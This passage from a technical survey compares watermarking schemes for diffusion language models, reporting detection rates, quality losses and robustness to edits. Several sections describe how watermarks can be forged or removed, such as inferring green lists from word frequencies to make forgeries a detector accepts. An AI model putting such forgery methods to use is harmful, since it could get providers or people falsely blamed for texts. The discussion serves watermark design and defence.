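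Raising δ improves detection but also raises perplexity. On LLaDA's C4 texts with γ = 0.5, the combined version detected 27.6% of texts at δ = 1, 92.0% at δ = 2 and 100% at δ = 5, with perplexities of 2.9, 4.0 and 7.6. Texts shorter than 50 tokens needed a δ of at least 5 for reliable detection, so a provider that wants to mark short messages has to accept noticeably worse writing.

### Saving time and memory

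Backward lists take a lot of computation. Hashing a left-hand token gives its green list directly, but finding every token that would make a given right-hand token green means running the hash for the whole vocabulary. DMark avoids doing this during generation by storing a table of all pairs in advance. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table has ten billion entries and takes up about 1.25 gigabytes at one bit each or 10 gigabytes at one byte each.

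LR-DWM, by Raban and colleagues, removes the need for the table. It hashes the right neighbour as it does the left, but with a separate key, to get a second green list for the current position. If only one neighbour is present, it uses that one, and if neither is, it leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it never has to guess a missing word.

This requires a new detector. Each list contains half the vocabulary, and each token scores +1 if it is on both its neighbours' lists, 0 if it is on one and −1 if it is on neither. Unmarked text averages zero, with a variance of 1/2 per token. Over 200 tokens, the total has a standard deviation of about 10, so a total of 30 would be three standard deviations above chance. Adjacent scores are not quite independent, because they share tokens, so Raban and colleagues estimate the real variance from human writing. They checked the threshold on 10,000 human-written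 texts of 400 tokens each.

In theory, LR-DWM should need about twice as much text as DMark for the same bias toward green tokens. The detector tests each pair of neighbouring tokens twice, once with each key, but the software can influence only the test for the token it chooses second. The other test adds only noise, which divides the detection score by √2.

Any such loss of quality was too small to see in 300-token answers from LLaDA. At a setting that detected 99% of marked texts, LR-DWM had a perplexity of 3.32 and DMark 3.28, with standard errors above 0.6. The scheme of Gloaguen and colleagues had a perplexity of 6.14, but the comparison is unfair because their scheme needs random sampling, while the other two ran with greedy decoding. Raban and colleagues acknowledge that sampling makes even the unmarked model considerably worse.

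LR-DWM's advantage in speed and memory is clearer. On an H100 graphics processor, it took about as much time and memory as generation without a watermark. DMark nearly doubled the peak memory, and the averaging scheme ran more slowly. Gloaguen and colleagues reported that their averaging scheme added 9 milliseconds per token. Their faster version, which computes the bonus only for positions the model is about to fill, ran about as fast as the simpler watermarks.

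### A harder test in LLaDA's default order

Most results for the averaging scheme come from a setting that a provider would be unlikely to choose. Kim, An and Han (2026) point out in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* that Gloaguen and colleagues used random order in their main experiments instead of LLaDA's default confidence-based order. Without a watermark, Kim and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 7.0 in random order and 3.7 in the default order.

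Kim and colleagues ran the official code for the averaging scheme in the default order, on the same 600 prompts, with answers of up to 256 tokens. At δ = 4 it detected 96.0% of the answers. This is below the original 99%, but the order is not the only difference, since Kim and colleagues kept every answer and Gloaguen and colleagues discarded short or very repetitive ones. Gloaguen and colleagues had also run a smaller test with an order that favours low-entropy positions, and found detection close to 100% at δ = 3.

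Discarding short answers matters more for Dream. When Kim and colleagues included all of Dream's answers, the averaging scheme detected only 56.5% of them at δ = 4 with random-order generation. About 44% of the answers were shorter than 192 characters, too short to carry a usable signal.

Quality also suffered in the default order, because many answers repeated themselves. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as looping if more than 15% of its four-word sequences repeated earlier ones. In the default order, 19.3% of LLaDA's unmarked answers looped, as did 30.5% of those marked with the averaging scheme at δ = 5. In random order, under 5% of answers looped with any method, so the original tests would not have revealed the problem.

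The cause is that the averaging scheme gives a bonus to a green pair of context and token every time it comes up, while the detector counts each distinct pair only once. This pushes the model to repeat green phrases even though the repeats add nothing to the detector's score. Kim and colleagues give no bonus to a pair that is already in the text. In their own scheme, this cut the share of looping answers at δ = 4 from 20.8% to 14.3% and raised the judge's rating by 0.44 points.

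### Learning the lists and the predictions

Kim and colleagues made two further changes, both of which use machine learning to get more signal from the same distortion.

The first concerns which tokens share a list. If the two leading candidates at a position are both green, the bonus raises them equally and gives the detector little evidence. Kim and colleagues divide the vocabulary into four fixed groups, called bands, and a keyed hash of the two preceding tokens determines which band is green. They choose the bands by examining the model's unmarked output and separating tokens that are often leading candidates for the same position. The two leading candidates then fall in the same band 17% of the time, compared with 25% for random bands.

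The key still picks the green band, so text written without the key has a one-in-four chance of a match at each new context, however the bands are drawn. When Kim and colleagues tried a learned green list without a key, the detector flagged 30% of human-written ELI5 answers at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. With keyed bands, it flagged 0.9%.

The other change improves the predictive bias. Gloaguen and colleagues use the model's current predictions for a candidate's right neighbour to estimate whether the candidate will make that neighbour green, but those predictions don't take the candidate into account. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, LLaDA is filling the blank after "have received investment from". Before it chooses, its leading predictions for the word after the blank are "wide" and "with". Choosing "individuals" changes them to "and" and "with", while choosing "a" makes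 "diverse" the leading prediction. Across 2,397 uncertain choices, placing a candidate changed the most likely neighbour 74% of the time.

Running the whole model again for each candidate gives the right predictions but makes generation at least 2.15 times slower. Kim and colleagues instead train a smaller network, built from copies of LLaDA's last eight layers, to estimate those predictions. It identifies the new most likely neighbour 61% of the time, compared with 26% for the old predictions, and makes generation about 1.5 times slower. The detector does not use this network, but each model needs its own version, which takes about 29 hours of processor time to train.

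The table compares the complete scheme with the averaging scheme on LLaDA in its default order. Gemma 4, another language model, rated the answers out of 10 and gave unmarked text 9.12.

| δ | TPR at 1% FPR: averaging | TPR at 1% FPR: learned | Judge: averaging | Judge: learned | Loops: averaging | Loops: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 69.5% | 9.13 | 9.29 | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 8.97 | 9.30 | 23.3% | 14.0% |
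| 4 | 96.0% | 96.2% | 8.62 | 9.32 | 26.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 98.3% | 8.15 | 9.26 | 30.5% | 12.2% |

The learned parts help detection mainly when the watermark is weak. At δ = 2, the bands added about 15 points and the predictor another 6. The lead over the averaging scheme was 18.2 points with one key but averaged 12.7 over five keys, so part of it came from the choice of key. At δ = 4 and above, both schemes detect nearly everything, and the advantage is in quality. That advantage comes from not rewarding repetition, a change a provider could make without training anything.

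The learned parts also depend on the kind of text used to train them. Kim and colleagues trained them on questions and instructions, then tested them on news articles and stories. The learned scheme was still 6 points ahead of the averaging scheme at δ = 2, but at δ = 4 it detected 91.6% of texts, while the averaging scheme detected 95.2%.

Computer code remains difficult for both schemes, because few of its tokens leave the model a real choice. At δ = 4, even after training on programming problems, the learned scheme detected 22.5% of programs on one set of problems and 17.7% on another. The averaging scheme detected 15.0% and 17.7%.

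## Can a watermark do without left-to-right context?

A watermark can work without left-to-right context. The simplest example is the fixed green list, which favours the same words at every position and so works on diffusion models without modification. But this constant preference shows up in word frequencies, which an attacker can use to forge the watermark. Two designs from 2026 vary the preference without relying on the preceding words. TANGO bases it on one nearby word that is already in place, and the global sketch watermark bases it on a running summary of the whole text.

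### The fixed green list

Arabi and colleagues tested the fixed green list on LLaDA and Dream, with both models generating tokens in confidence-based order. Each model continued web pages from C4 with 128 new tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and δ = 5. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 98% of LLaDA's marked texts and all of Dream's. But the watermark made the text much worse. Perplexity rose from 4.2 to 7.6 on LLaDA and from 3.8 to 9.1 on Dream. On Dream, 62% of marked texts collapsed into a repeated phrase, compared with 20% of unmarked ones. The perplexity figures exclude collapsed texts, because repetition would have lowered them.

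It is unclear whether the averaging scheme described above works better than the fixed list. On LLaDA, Gloaguen and colleagues found that averaging detected more texts at the same perplexity, especially when both watermarks were weak. They suggest this is because averaging draws on the model's predictions for the whole text, while the fixed list adjusts each position separately. Arabi and colleagues found no such advantage. In their tests, averaging detected 64% of texts when it raised perplexity by 14%, while the fixed list detected 58% for a rise of about 10% and 83% for a rise of about 20%. Gloaguen and colleagues tested texts that were about twice as long and generated in random order, so the advantage they found may not carry over to short texts generated in confidence-based order.

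The fixed list also makes false positives harder to control. A context hash makes "the" green after some words and red after others, but a fixed list gives it the same color everywhere. A key might happen to make several very common tokens green. If those tokens account for 10% of ordinary writing and a quarter of the remaining tokens are green too, unmarked text is 32.5% green instead of 25%. Its average z-score is then about 2.4 at 200 tokens and 4.9 at 800, so the test would usually flag a long human-written article as watermarked.

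Arabi and colleagues' data show a sign of this problem. On one set of 100 unmarked LLaDA texts, the fixed list needed a threshold of z = 4.15 to get a 1% false-positive rate, whereas theory gives 2.33. A threshold based on 100 texts is imprecise, but the gap is large. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) recommends that each provider check the false-positive rate of its own key on the kind of content it expects.

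### A pattern laid over positions

PatternMark favours a different half of the vocabulary depending on the position being filled. In *A Watermark for Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the vocabulary into two halves, A and B, and fix a sequence of these letters before generation starts. In the version they tested, the letters alternate, starting with either A or B at random. Whichever position the model fills next, the software looks up its letter and favours that half.

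The detector labels each token A or B and counts short stretches in which the labels alternate perfectly. In unmarked text, each label should behave like a coin toss, so a stretch of four alternates with probability 1/8 and a stretch of five with probability 1/16. Overlapping stretches are not independent, so the software calculates the exact distribution of the count instead of using a z-test. An inserted word disrupts only the stretches that contain it, because detection does not depend on where the sequence began.

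These tests date from 2024, before LLaDA. They used ProteinMPNN, which designs proteins as sequences of amino acids, and CMLM, which translates text. Like LLaDA, both can fill positions out of order. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Task | Watermark | Detected | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | none | – | 85.5 |
| Proteins | fixed green list, δ = 1.5 | 85.1% | 83.6 |
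| Proteins | PatternMark, δ = 1.5 | 99.9% | 84.0 |
| Translation | none | – | 32.9 |
| Translation | fixed green list, δ = 5 | 95.4% | 22.2 |
| Translation | PatternMark, δ = 5 | 98.0% | 24.2 |

The quality measure for proteins is pLDDT, a structure-prediction program's confidence in the protein's shape. For translations it is BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. PatternMark did better than the fixed list on both tasks, but it lowered the translations' BLEU score by about a quarter. Reducing δ to 4 brought the score back up to 29.4 but cut detection to 79%. Each token in the translations had to carry a strong signal because they were only 50 to 100 tokens long, compared with 300 to 500 for the proteins.

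Random changes to 30% of the amino acids cut PatternMark's detection rate to 66% and the fixed list's to 54%.

On LLaDA, Gloaguen and colleagues found that averaging also detected more texts than PatternMark at the same perplexity. They consider PatternMark, whose two halves stay the same in every text, open to both forgery and removal, like the fixed list.

### What a constant preference gives away

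Removing a watermark lets someone pass off AI text as human, while forging one makes it look as if a provider's model wrote a text it did not. According to *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026), forgery does more harm than removal because it can get a provider or a person blamed for a text they had nothing to do with.

The fixed list is vulnerable because green tokens become more common in marked text and red tokens less common. Arabi and colleagues prove that, if the model's own predictions stay the same, this holds on average for every token in the vocabulary. With unlimited text, the change in frequency would therefore reveal the whole list.

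A limited amount of marked text reveals part of the green list. Arabi and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen green token showed a larger increase than a randomly chosen red one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 74% with 25 marked texts from LLaDA, 81% with 100 and 82% with 200. They used this partial knowledge to forge texts, and the detector accepted all of them, even at a threshold of z = 4.

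### TANGO: a rule for pairs of tokens

In September 2026, Arabi and colleagues published TANGO, which they designed to keep the key out of these frequencies. The key assigns every token one of three colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The software sorts the vocabulary along a secret direction in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, and cuts the sorted list into three equal parts, one for each colour. Words with similar meanings therefore tend to share a colour.

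The watermark is a rule, called a checksum, that the colours of two tokens two places apart should add up to a multiple of three. In "The ferry left before the storm", "before" is two places to the left of "storm". If "before" has colour 1, the software favours colour 2 for the last word. If "before" has colour 2, the software favours colour 1, and if "before" has colour 0, it favours colour 0.

The software favours a colour by adding 5 to the logits of all its tokens. A colour that had a third of the probability rises to 99%, and one that had only 1% rises to 60%, which helps explain why the watermark reduces quality.

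The software can watermark a token before its left-hand partner is filled in by using the token two places to the right instead. If both are still masked, it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Using either side raises the share of marked pairs on LLaDA from about 60% to about 75%. The share stays below 100% because the software uses only the left-hand partner when both are in place.

### Why the word frequencies stay the same

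Take a token with a probability of 10%, and assume that each colour has a third of the total probability. When the software favours this token's colour, its probability rises to 29.6%. When the software favours either of the other colours, it falls to 0.2%. If each colour gets its turn a third of the time, the average is

(29.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 10%

so the token appears as often as it would without the watermark. Arabi and colleagues prove that this holds for every token if the colours always have equal probability and the favoured colour changes unpredictably from one position to the next.

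Real text meets neither condition exactly. With the default key, the three colours account for 32%, 29% and 39% of the tokens in ordinary web text. Even so, ranking tokens by how much more common they had become put a pair of tokens from different colours in the right order 50.4% of the time on LLaDA and 50.1% on Dream, no better than guessing. The detector accepted none of the forgeries based on word frequencies.

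### Testing a text for the rule

The detector needs only the key and the text. It colours the tokens and counts the pairs that satisfy the rule. By chance, a third of them should. For T pairs with C matches, the score is

z = (C − T/3) / √(2T/9)

A text of 128 tokens has 126 pairs, so the expected number of matches by chance is 42, with a standard deviation of 5.3. If 70 pairs match, the z-score is 5.3.

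This calculation assumes that the colours of nearby words are unrelated, which is only roughly true. Adjacent words have the most strongly related colours, so TANGO uses words two places apart. On LLaDA, a threshold of z = 4 flagged none of 500 human-written texts. On Dream, which has a different vocabulary and embeddings, the same threshold flagged 1% of 300 texts, far more than the theoretical 3 in 100,000. A provider would therefore need to set the threshold separately for each model.

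### Detection before and after edits

Arabi and colleagues tested TANGO under the same conditions as the fixed list, with 200 texts per method on LLaDA and 100 on Dream. They measured detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Watermark | Unedited | 30% of words deleted | 30% replaced by synonyms | 20% extra words inserted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | TANGO | 97% | 68% | 92% | 91% | 7.2 |
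| LLaDA | fixed green list | 98% | 96% | 94% | 98% | 7.6 |
| Dream | TANGO | 100% | 73% | 98% | 97% | 7.8 |
| Dream | fixed green list | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 9.1 |

TANGO roughly matches the fixed list on unedited text, at slightly lower perplexity, but deletion is its main weakness. It also reduced the share of Dream's texts that collapsed into repetition from 62% to 31%.

The effect of random replacement follows from a simple rule. A pair keeps its signal only if both of its tokens survive. If an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, that happens with probability

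0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

so the expected z-score falls to 49% of its original value. The detector would need about four times as much text to make up for this. The fixed list scores each token separately, so it keeps 70% of its score and needs about twice as much text.

Synonyms do less damage than this rule predicts, because a synonym often has the same colour as the word it replaces. Deletion does more damage, because a pair stays two places apart only if the word between its members also survives. If an editor deletes 30% of the tokens at random, TANGO's expected score falls to about 41% of its original value, and the fixed list's falls to about 84%. This fits the gap between 68% and 96% on LLaDA.

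A stronger bias can recover much of the loss. When Arabi and colleagues raised it from 5 to 8, TANGO detected 93% of LLaDA's texts after deletion, but perplexity rose to 13.5. Paraphrasing moves words relative to one another, so it also hurts TANGO more than it does the fixed list.

### How often forgeries succeed

An attacker can't find TANGO's key by counting single tokens, but pairs of tokens still carry information about it. Arabi and colleagues tested forgeries based on what an attacker could learn about pairs from 200 marked texts. They compared these with forgeries of the fixed list, using the same two strengths for both. Strength is how hard the forger pushes the text toward the suspected pattern.

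| Strength of the forgery | Accepted by TANGO's detector | Accepted by the fixed list's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 51% |
| 8 | 55% | 98% |

Both detectors used thresholds that flag 1% of unmarked texts, z = 1.96 for TANGO and z = 4.15 for the fixed list. Raising TANGO's threshold to z = 4 cut the share of stronger forgeries it accepted from 55% to 23%. The stronger forgeries of TANGO also read less naturally, with a perplexity of 21.1 compared with 13.1 for unmarked text.

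These rates probably understate the risk to a busy provider, whose customers could collect far more than 200 texts. In a cruder test that did not try to produce fluent writing, forgeries of TANGO succeeded 12% of the time with 25 marked texts to learn from and 74% with 200. Arabi and colleagues recommend changing the key regularly to limit how much text anyone can collect under one key. The detector then has to test each text against every key in use, which raises the chance of a false positive.

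It isn't known whether TANGO is harder to forge than the averaging scheme. At δ = 4, pair counts revealed roughly as much about one scheme's key as about the other's, but Arabi and colleagues did not test forgeries of the averaging scheme. Janas, Pieprzyk and Morawiecki (2026), in *Synchronization-Free Algebraic Fingerprints for Large Language Models*, also place their signal in pairs of neighbouring tokens, but they analyse the diffusion version only mathematically.

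### Steering a summary of the whole text

A masked diffusion model predicts every blank at once, so watermarking software can estimate what the finished text will contain while the model is still writing it. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhao, 2026) uses these estimates to steer a summary of the entire text, called a sketch.

A sketch is a list of numbers made by sorting tokens into buckets. In each of several rows, the key assigns every token to one bucket and gives it a plus or a minus sign. Each time the token appears, the software adds or subtracts one in that bucket. Dividing every total by the square root of the text's length gives the sketch h. The key also sets a target u, which is +1 or −1 for each bucket. The detector computes

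S = 2 × (u · h) − λ × |h|²

where u · h measures how well the sketch agrees with the target, |h|² is the sum of the squared bucket values, and λ sets the penalty for large values. The score is highest when h equals u/λ, so the watermark aims for a particular level in each bucket.

On each later pass, the software estimates the final sketch by counting the tokens already in place and adding the expected contribution of the masked positions, based on the model's probabilities. It then favours tokens that would move each bucket toward its best level. For a bucket with a target of +1 and λ = 2, that level is 0.5. If the bucket's estimate is 0.2, the software favours tokens with a plus sign there, and if it is 0.7, tokens with a minus sign. The same word can therefore be favoured on one pass and disfavoured on the next. As λ shrinks, these reversals become rarer and the scheme approaches a fixed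 green list.

Zhao proves three kinds of result:

- **Distortion.** The KL divergence between marked and unmarked text is no more than the sum of the expected divergences on each pass, so a provider could set a total limit and divide it among the passes. For small changes, using the same steering strength at every masked position gives the most signal for a given divergence. But KL divergence is an imperfect measure of quality, as Gloaguen and colleagues found with their own limit.
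- **False positives.** For any text written without the key, the probability that a randomly chosen key gives a score of at least τ is no more than e^(−λτ/2). A threshold of 9.2/λ therefore keeps the rate at or below 1%. This is an average over keys, so one particular key could do worse on common kinds of text. Zhao considers the bound too cautious for practical use and recommends setting the threshold from unmarked samples.
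- **Robustness.** Replacing E tokens in a text of N tokens moves the sketch by at most 2E√(d/N), where d is the number of rows. The largest possible loss of score grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits. Moving words or sentences around does not change the score at all, because the sketch is a sum.

None of this gives a detection rate. The robustness result limits how much an edit can lower the score, but Zhao does not prove how high a marked text scores before editing. The paper also has no experiments and no result on forgery. Each token keeps its buckets and signs throughout, so word frequencies could still reveal something about them.

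### Surviving edits or resisting forgery

The rule that gave 0.49 for TANGO also applies to watermarks that hash several tokens. The more tokens a preference depends on, the more of them have to survive.

| What the preference depends on | Tokens that must survive | Score left after random replacement of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (fixed green list) | 1 | 70% |
| one other token (TANGO) | 2 | 49% |
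| two preceding tokens | 3 | 34% |
| four preceding tokens | 5 | 17% |

Experiments on other watermarks show the same pattern. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports that widening the context from two tokens to four made almost no difference on unedited text but sharply reduced performance after scattered edits. *AutoMark* (2026) found that shorter contexts survive more edits, but they also recur more often across texts.

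That repetition gives an attacker more examples of the same preference. Watermarks that use longer contexts are harder to forge but easier to remove, according to earlier work that *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* reviews. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, cites a broader finding by Pang and colleagues that robust watermarks are inherently vulnerable to forgery.

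Which weakness matters more depends on how the provider uses the watermark. Arabi and colleagues argue that a provider whose detections must withstand forgery should accept weaker detection after deletion. Forgery matters less to a provider that only wants to keep its own output out of future training data, since a forged text would just be left out. That provider could reasonably choose the fixed list.

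## Can the mark leave the model's probabilities unchanged?

The mark can leave the model's probabilities unchanged at a single position, but this isn't guaranteed over a whole text. The Gumbel rule picks each token with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it, and it works in any writing order if its keyed numbers depend on the position instead of the preceding words. But a diffusion model may draw several times for the same position, and the published Gumbel schemes use the same numbers each time, so the probability of a finished text can differ from what it would be without the mark. The rule also leaves little signal where the model is confident, and diffusion models usually fill those positions first.

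### One row of numbers for each position

Bagchi, Bhimaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, built a position-keyed Gumbel watermark for LLaDA. The key and the position produce a row of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each token in the vocabulary. On every pass, the software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p) at each masked position, where r is the token's number in the row and p is the model's probability for that token. It then re-masks the picks with the lowest probabilities and runs the model again, using the same rows with the new probabilities. All the rows exist before the model writes anything, which makes them a rough counterpart of an image model's initial noise.

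The detector looks up r for each token in the finished text and takes the mean of −ln(1 − r), as in the autoregressive version. But if someone cuts the first few words, every remaining token lines up with the wrong row. Bagchi and colleagues therefore repeat the rows in a short cycle of length m. With m = 5, positions 1, 6 and 11 share a row. Only five alignments are possible, however many words are missing from the front, so the detector tries all five and flags the text if any gives a mean above the threshold.

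Bagchi and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that marked text has the same distribution as unmarked text, "if the effects of the pseudorandom seed are negligible". The proof applies Aaronson's argument to a single draw with fresh, uniform numbers. The second theorem limits false positives. For an unmarked text of L tokens and a threshold of 1 + ζ (zeta), the probability of a false positive is at most

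m × e^(−L × (ζ − ln(1 + ζ)))

With their threshold of 1.19 and m = 10, this limit falls to 1% at about 430 tokens and to about one in a million at 1,000.

The second proof assumes that every position has its own row, but a short cycle reuses rows. If "the" appears 18 times in an essay and m = 5, those 18 tokens share at most five numbers, so one lucky number can count several times. The detector flagged 2.3% of unmarked texts. Bagchi and colleagues had aimed for at most 1%, but they set the threshold on only 100 prompts, which alone could explain the difference.

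### Lower quality than the theorem implies

A watermark that left the output distribution unchanged would also leave the average quality unchanged. The main test used 1,000 open-ended prompts from WaterBench, and GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10. The green lists in the table also depend on position, and they add δ = 8 to green tokens during the first 20 passes only.

| Watermark | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts cleared | Perplexity | Judge |
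|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 10.4 | 8.33 |
| Gumbel | 96.0% | 97.7% | 10.7 | 7.60 |
| green list, γ = 0.25 | 94.0% | 97.2% | 10.5 | 8.04 |
| green list, γ = 0.1 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 9.9 | 7.22 |

The Gumbel watermark lowered the score by 0.73 points, more than a green list with nearly as high a detection rate. Perplexity barely reflected the drop. The judge's rating for consistency fell the most, from 8.95 to 7.85.

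The short cycle is one likely cause. With m = 2, all odd positions share a row, so a token with a very high number there gets an advantage at every second position. Bagchi and colleagues varied m on 500 prompts, after cutting a random amount from the start of each answer. The judge's score was 5.96 with m = 2, 6.48 with m = 5 and 6.79 with m = 10, compared with 7.09 for unmarked text. Detection stayed between 96% and 99%. A longer cycle recovers much of the quality, but it gives the detector more alignments to try and more chances of a false positive.

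Using the same row on every pass can also change the text, even with no cycle at all. Suppose the model gives "ferry" 60% and "boat" 40% at some position, and these figures stay the same on the next pass. On the first pass, the software keeps "ferry" if it draws it but re-masks "boat" as too improbable. On the second pass, it keeps whatever it draws. Without a watermark, "ferry" ends up in the text with probability

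0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

With the watermark, the second draw uses the same numbers and probabilities as the first, so it produces "boat" again. As a result, "ferry" appears only 60% of the time, and "boat" appears 40% of the time instead of 16%. The theorem holds for the first draw but not for the second, because the second happens only under keys that have already produced "boat".

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In a test on 100 prompts, Bagchi and colleagues found that the number of passes they marked did not affect the judge's scores, which suggests that the short cycle is the larger problem.

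A third kind of reuse affects a provider's whole output. The keyed numbers are the scheme's only source of randomness, so under one key and one starting row the same prompt always gets the same answer. Answers to different prompts also share the rows, so a token with a high number in the first row is favored as the first token of each. Luxembourg and colleagues note, citing a 2026 analysis of unbiased watermarks, that repeated generation under one key can distort the distribution even when each generation is unbiased. Using a new key for every answer would avoid this, but the detector would have to try every key.

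### Why confident positions carry little signal

The Gumbel rule has a second limitation, which follows from the proof of the first theorem. Suppose a token has probability p and its keyed number is x. It wins if every other token has a lower value of r^(1/p), and this happens with probability x^((1 − p)/p). Averaging over all values of x up to some limit c gives

p × c^(1/p)

which is the probability that the token wins with a number no larger than c. The token wins with probability p overall, so dividing by p gives c^(1/p), the distribution of the winner's number. A uniform random number U has the same distribution once it is raised to the power p. The winner's r therefore behaves like U^p.

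If p = 1, r is U, as in unmarked text. If p = 0.5, r is the square root of U, which tends to be closer to 1. The expected value of −ln(1 − r) is the harmonic number of 1/p, which equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n when 1/p is a whole number n.

| Probability of the chosen token | Expected score | Gain over unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 1.08 |
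| 0.05 | 3.60 | 2.60 |

Consider a position where one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%. On average, the score there is

0.95 × 1.03 + 0.05 × 3.60 = 1.16

About four fifths of the gain comes from the rare cases where the sampler picks the less likely token. At an average score of 1.16 per token, the detector would catch roughly half of 200-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. But confidence-based ordering tends to re-mask improbable picks. If the software discarded all of them and kept only the tokens that had 95% probability, the average would fall to 1.03, and the detector would need nearly 5,000 tokens per text to match that detection rate.

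Reusing the same numbers on every pass partly offsets this, because the reuse that distorts the text also helps the detector. In the ferry example, it kept "boat" in the text more often, and "boat" carries more signal.

Arabi and colleagues tested a Gumbel watermark on LLaDA with confidence-based generation order, using 200 texts of 128 tokens at temperature 1. They detected 15% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUROC was 0.815, meaning a random marked text outscored a random unmarked one 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The mark reduced quality only slightly, raising perplexity from 4.2 to 4.6.

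This result does not apply directly to Bagchi and colleagues' scheme. Arabi and colleagues computed the numbers from the preceding token, as an autoregressive model would. When that token was still masked, the software sampled without the key, but the detector still scored the position. A position-keyed watermark doesn't depend on the preceding token, so every position is sampled with the key.

Missing context cannot be the whole explanation, because detection also improved when Arabi and colleagues raised the temperature in a second set of runs. A higher temperature gives the model more choice but does not supply missing neighbours. Detection rose from 13% at temperature 1 to 48% at 1.2 and 97% at 1.5. The writing got worse as detection improved, with perplexity rising from 4.6 to 6.2 and then 20.6.

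Position-keyed versions are just as sensitive to how much choice the model has. In tests by Luxembourg and colleagues on the original LLaDA, one version's mark was detected in 97% of answers to financial questions at a 1% false-positive rate, but in only 12% of code completions. On the same code task at a 5% false-positive rate, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.6 increased detection from 27% to 73% but reduced the completions' similarity to the correct code from 56.6 to 53.0, compared with 58.0 for unmarked code.

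### Correlating the numbers at nearby positions

Independent random numbers at neighbouring positions can favour words that do not fit together. Li and He (*SAC-Copula*, August 2026) argue that this suits diffusion models badly, since those models fill in and compare neighbouring words together. In their scheme, a token with a high number at one position tends to have high numbers at nearby positions.

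To build the numbers, the software uses the key to generate two sequences of normally distributed random values for each token in the vocabulary, with one value per position. It smooths the first sequence with a weighted average over 39 positions and rescales it to a variance of 1. It then adds 0.6 times the smoothed sequence to 0.8 times the other. Since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, each sum also has a variance of 1. Values at neighbouring positions have a correlation of about 0.36.

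The last step converts each value to Gumbel noise by matching percentiles, so a value at the 90th percentile of the normal distribution becomes the value at the 90th percentile of the Gumbel distribution. This construction, called a Gaussian copula, gives each value a Gumbel distribution while keeping neighbouring values correlated.

The guarantee covers one position in a fixed context. The numbers for different tokens are still independent there, so each token is chosen with the probability the model gave it. Li and He state that the guarantee does not extend to the whole text. Their scheme also uses the same numbers on every pass, so the ferry problem remains.

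They compared it with independent Gumbel noise under the same settings. The main test, on LLaDA, used 200 ELI5 questions. In the table, a LLaDA text failed if its perplexity was above 100, and a Dream text failed if it collapsed according to a composite measure.

| Model and texts | Noise | TPR at 1% FPR | 99th percentile of perplexity | Failed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, ELI5 | independent | 81.5% | 4,257 | 3.5% |
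| LLaDA, ELI5 | correlated | 98.0% | 100 | 1.0% |
| Dream, ELI5 | independent | 100% | 5,988 | 24.5% |
| Dream, ELI5 | correlated | 99.5% | 241 | 4.0% |
| LLaDA, C4 | independent | 41.5% | 35,740 | 10.5% |
| LLaDA, C4 | correlated | 67.0% | 495 | 3.0% |

Correlated noise mainly prevents severe failures and barely improves the typical text. On LLaDA's ELI5 answers, the median perplexity was 8.3 with correlated noise, 8.4 with independent noise, and 6.4 without a mark. Severe failures on that set fell only from seven texts to two, although the other two sets show the same pattern.

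Too much correlation hurts both detection and the quality of the text. When Li and He used only the smoothed sequence, detection on ELI5 fell back to 83%, and the answers became more repetitive and less varied. This makes sense because a token with a high number then has an advantage across a whole stretch of text.

The detector accounts for the correlation when it combines evidence from neighbouring tokens, and it needs samples of unmarked text from the model to do this. With 500 samples, a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts flagged 0.5%. With 200 it flagged 5.1%, and with 50 it flagged 28.9%. The kind of text also matters, since a threshold set on Wikipedia articles wrongly flagged 6.5% of LLaDA's unmarked answers. A provider that used this detector to make accusations would need a large and representative sample of unmarked text.

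### Marking a block of tokens together

The schemes described so far draw each token separately. TIDEmark, which Luxembourg and colleagues published in November 2026, can redraw a finished block of 32 tokens at once. It puts the signal in how the tokens combine, without changing the probabilities at any position.

Suppose a block has two positions. The first is equally likely to be "boat" or "ferry", and the second "left" or "sailed". The key puts the block in one of two states. In state 1, the software writes either "boat left" or "ferry sailed", with equal probability. In state 2, it writes either "boat sailed" or "ferry left". Each word still appears half the time in either state, so the mark can't be detected from one position alone. The detector gets the state from the key and checks whether the pair fits it. Marked text always fits, whereas unmarked text would fit only half the time.

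The real scheme has 256 states, and the key and the block's place in the text determine which one applies. For each state, the key also assigns a random score to every pair of tokens. The software then looks for the joint distribution over the block's tokens and the state with the highest expected score. This distribution must keep the model's probabilities at each position and make all the states equally likely.

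This is a form of optimal transport, a family of problems about finding the best way to move fixed quantities from sources to destinations. Here the quantities are probabilities, and the best way is the one that gives the highest scores overall. The software solves this problem, then draws the whole block from the part of the solution that belongs to the current state.

Solving this directly would be impossible, because even with only 20 candidates per position, a block of 32 tokens has 20³² possible combinations. Luxembourg and colleagues therefore score only 31 pairs, which link the positions in a chain or another tree-shaped pattern. The software can then work along the links, adjusting the weights until every position has the right probabilities. Each round of adjustment takes time proportional to the length of the block.

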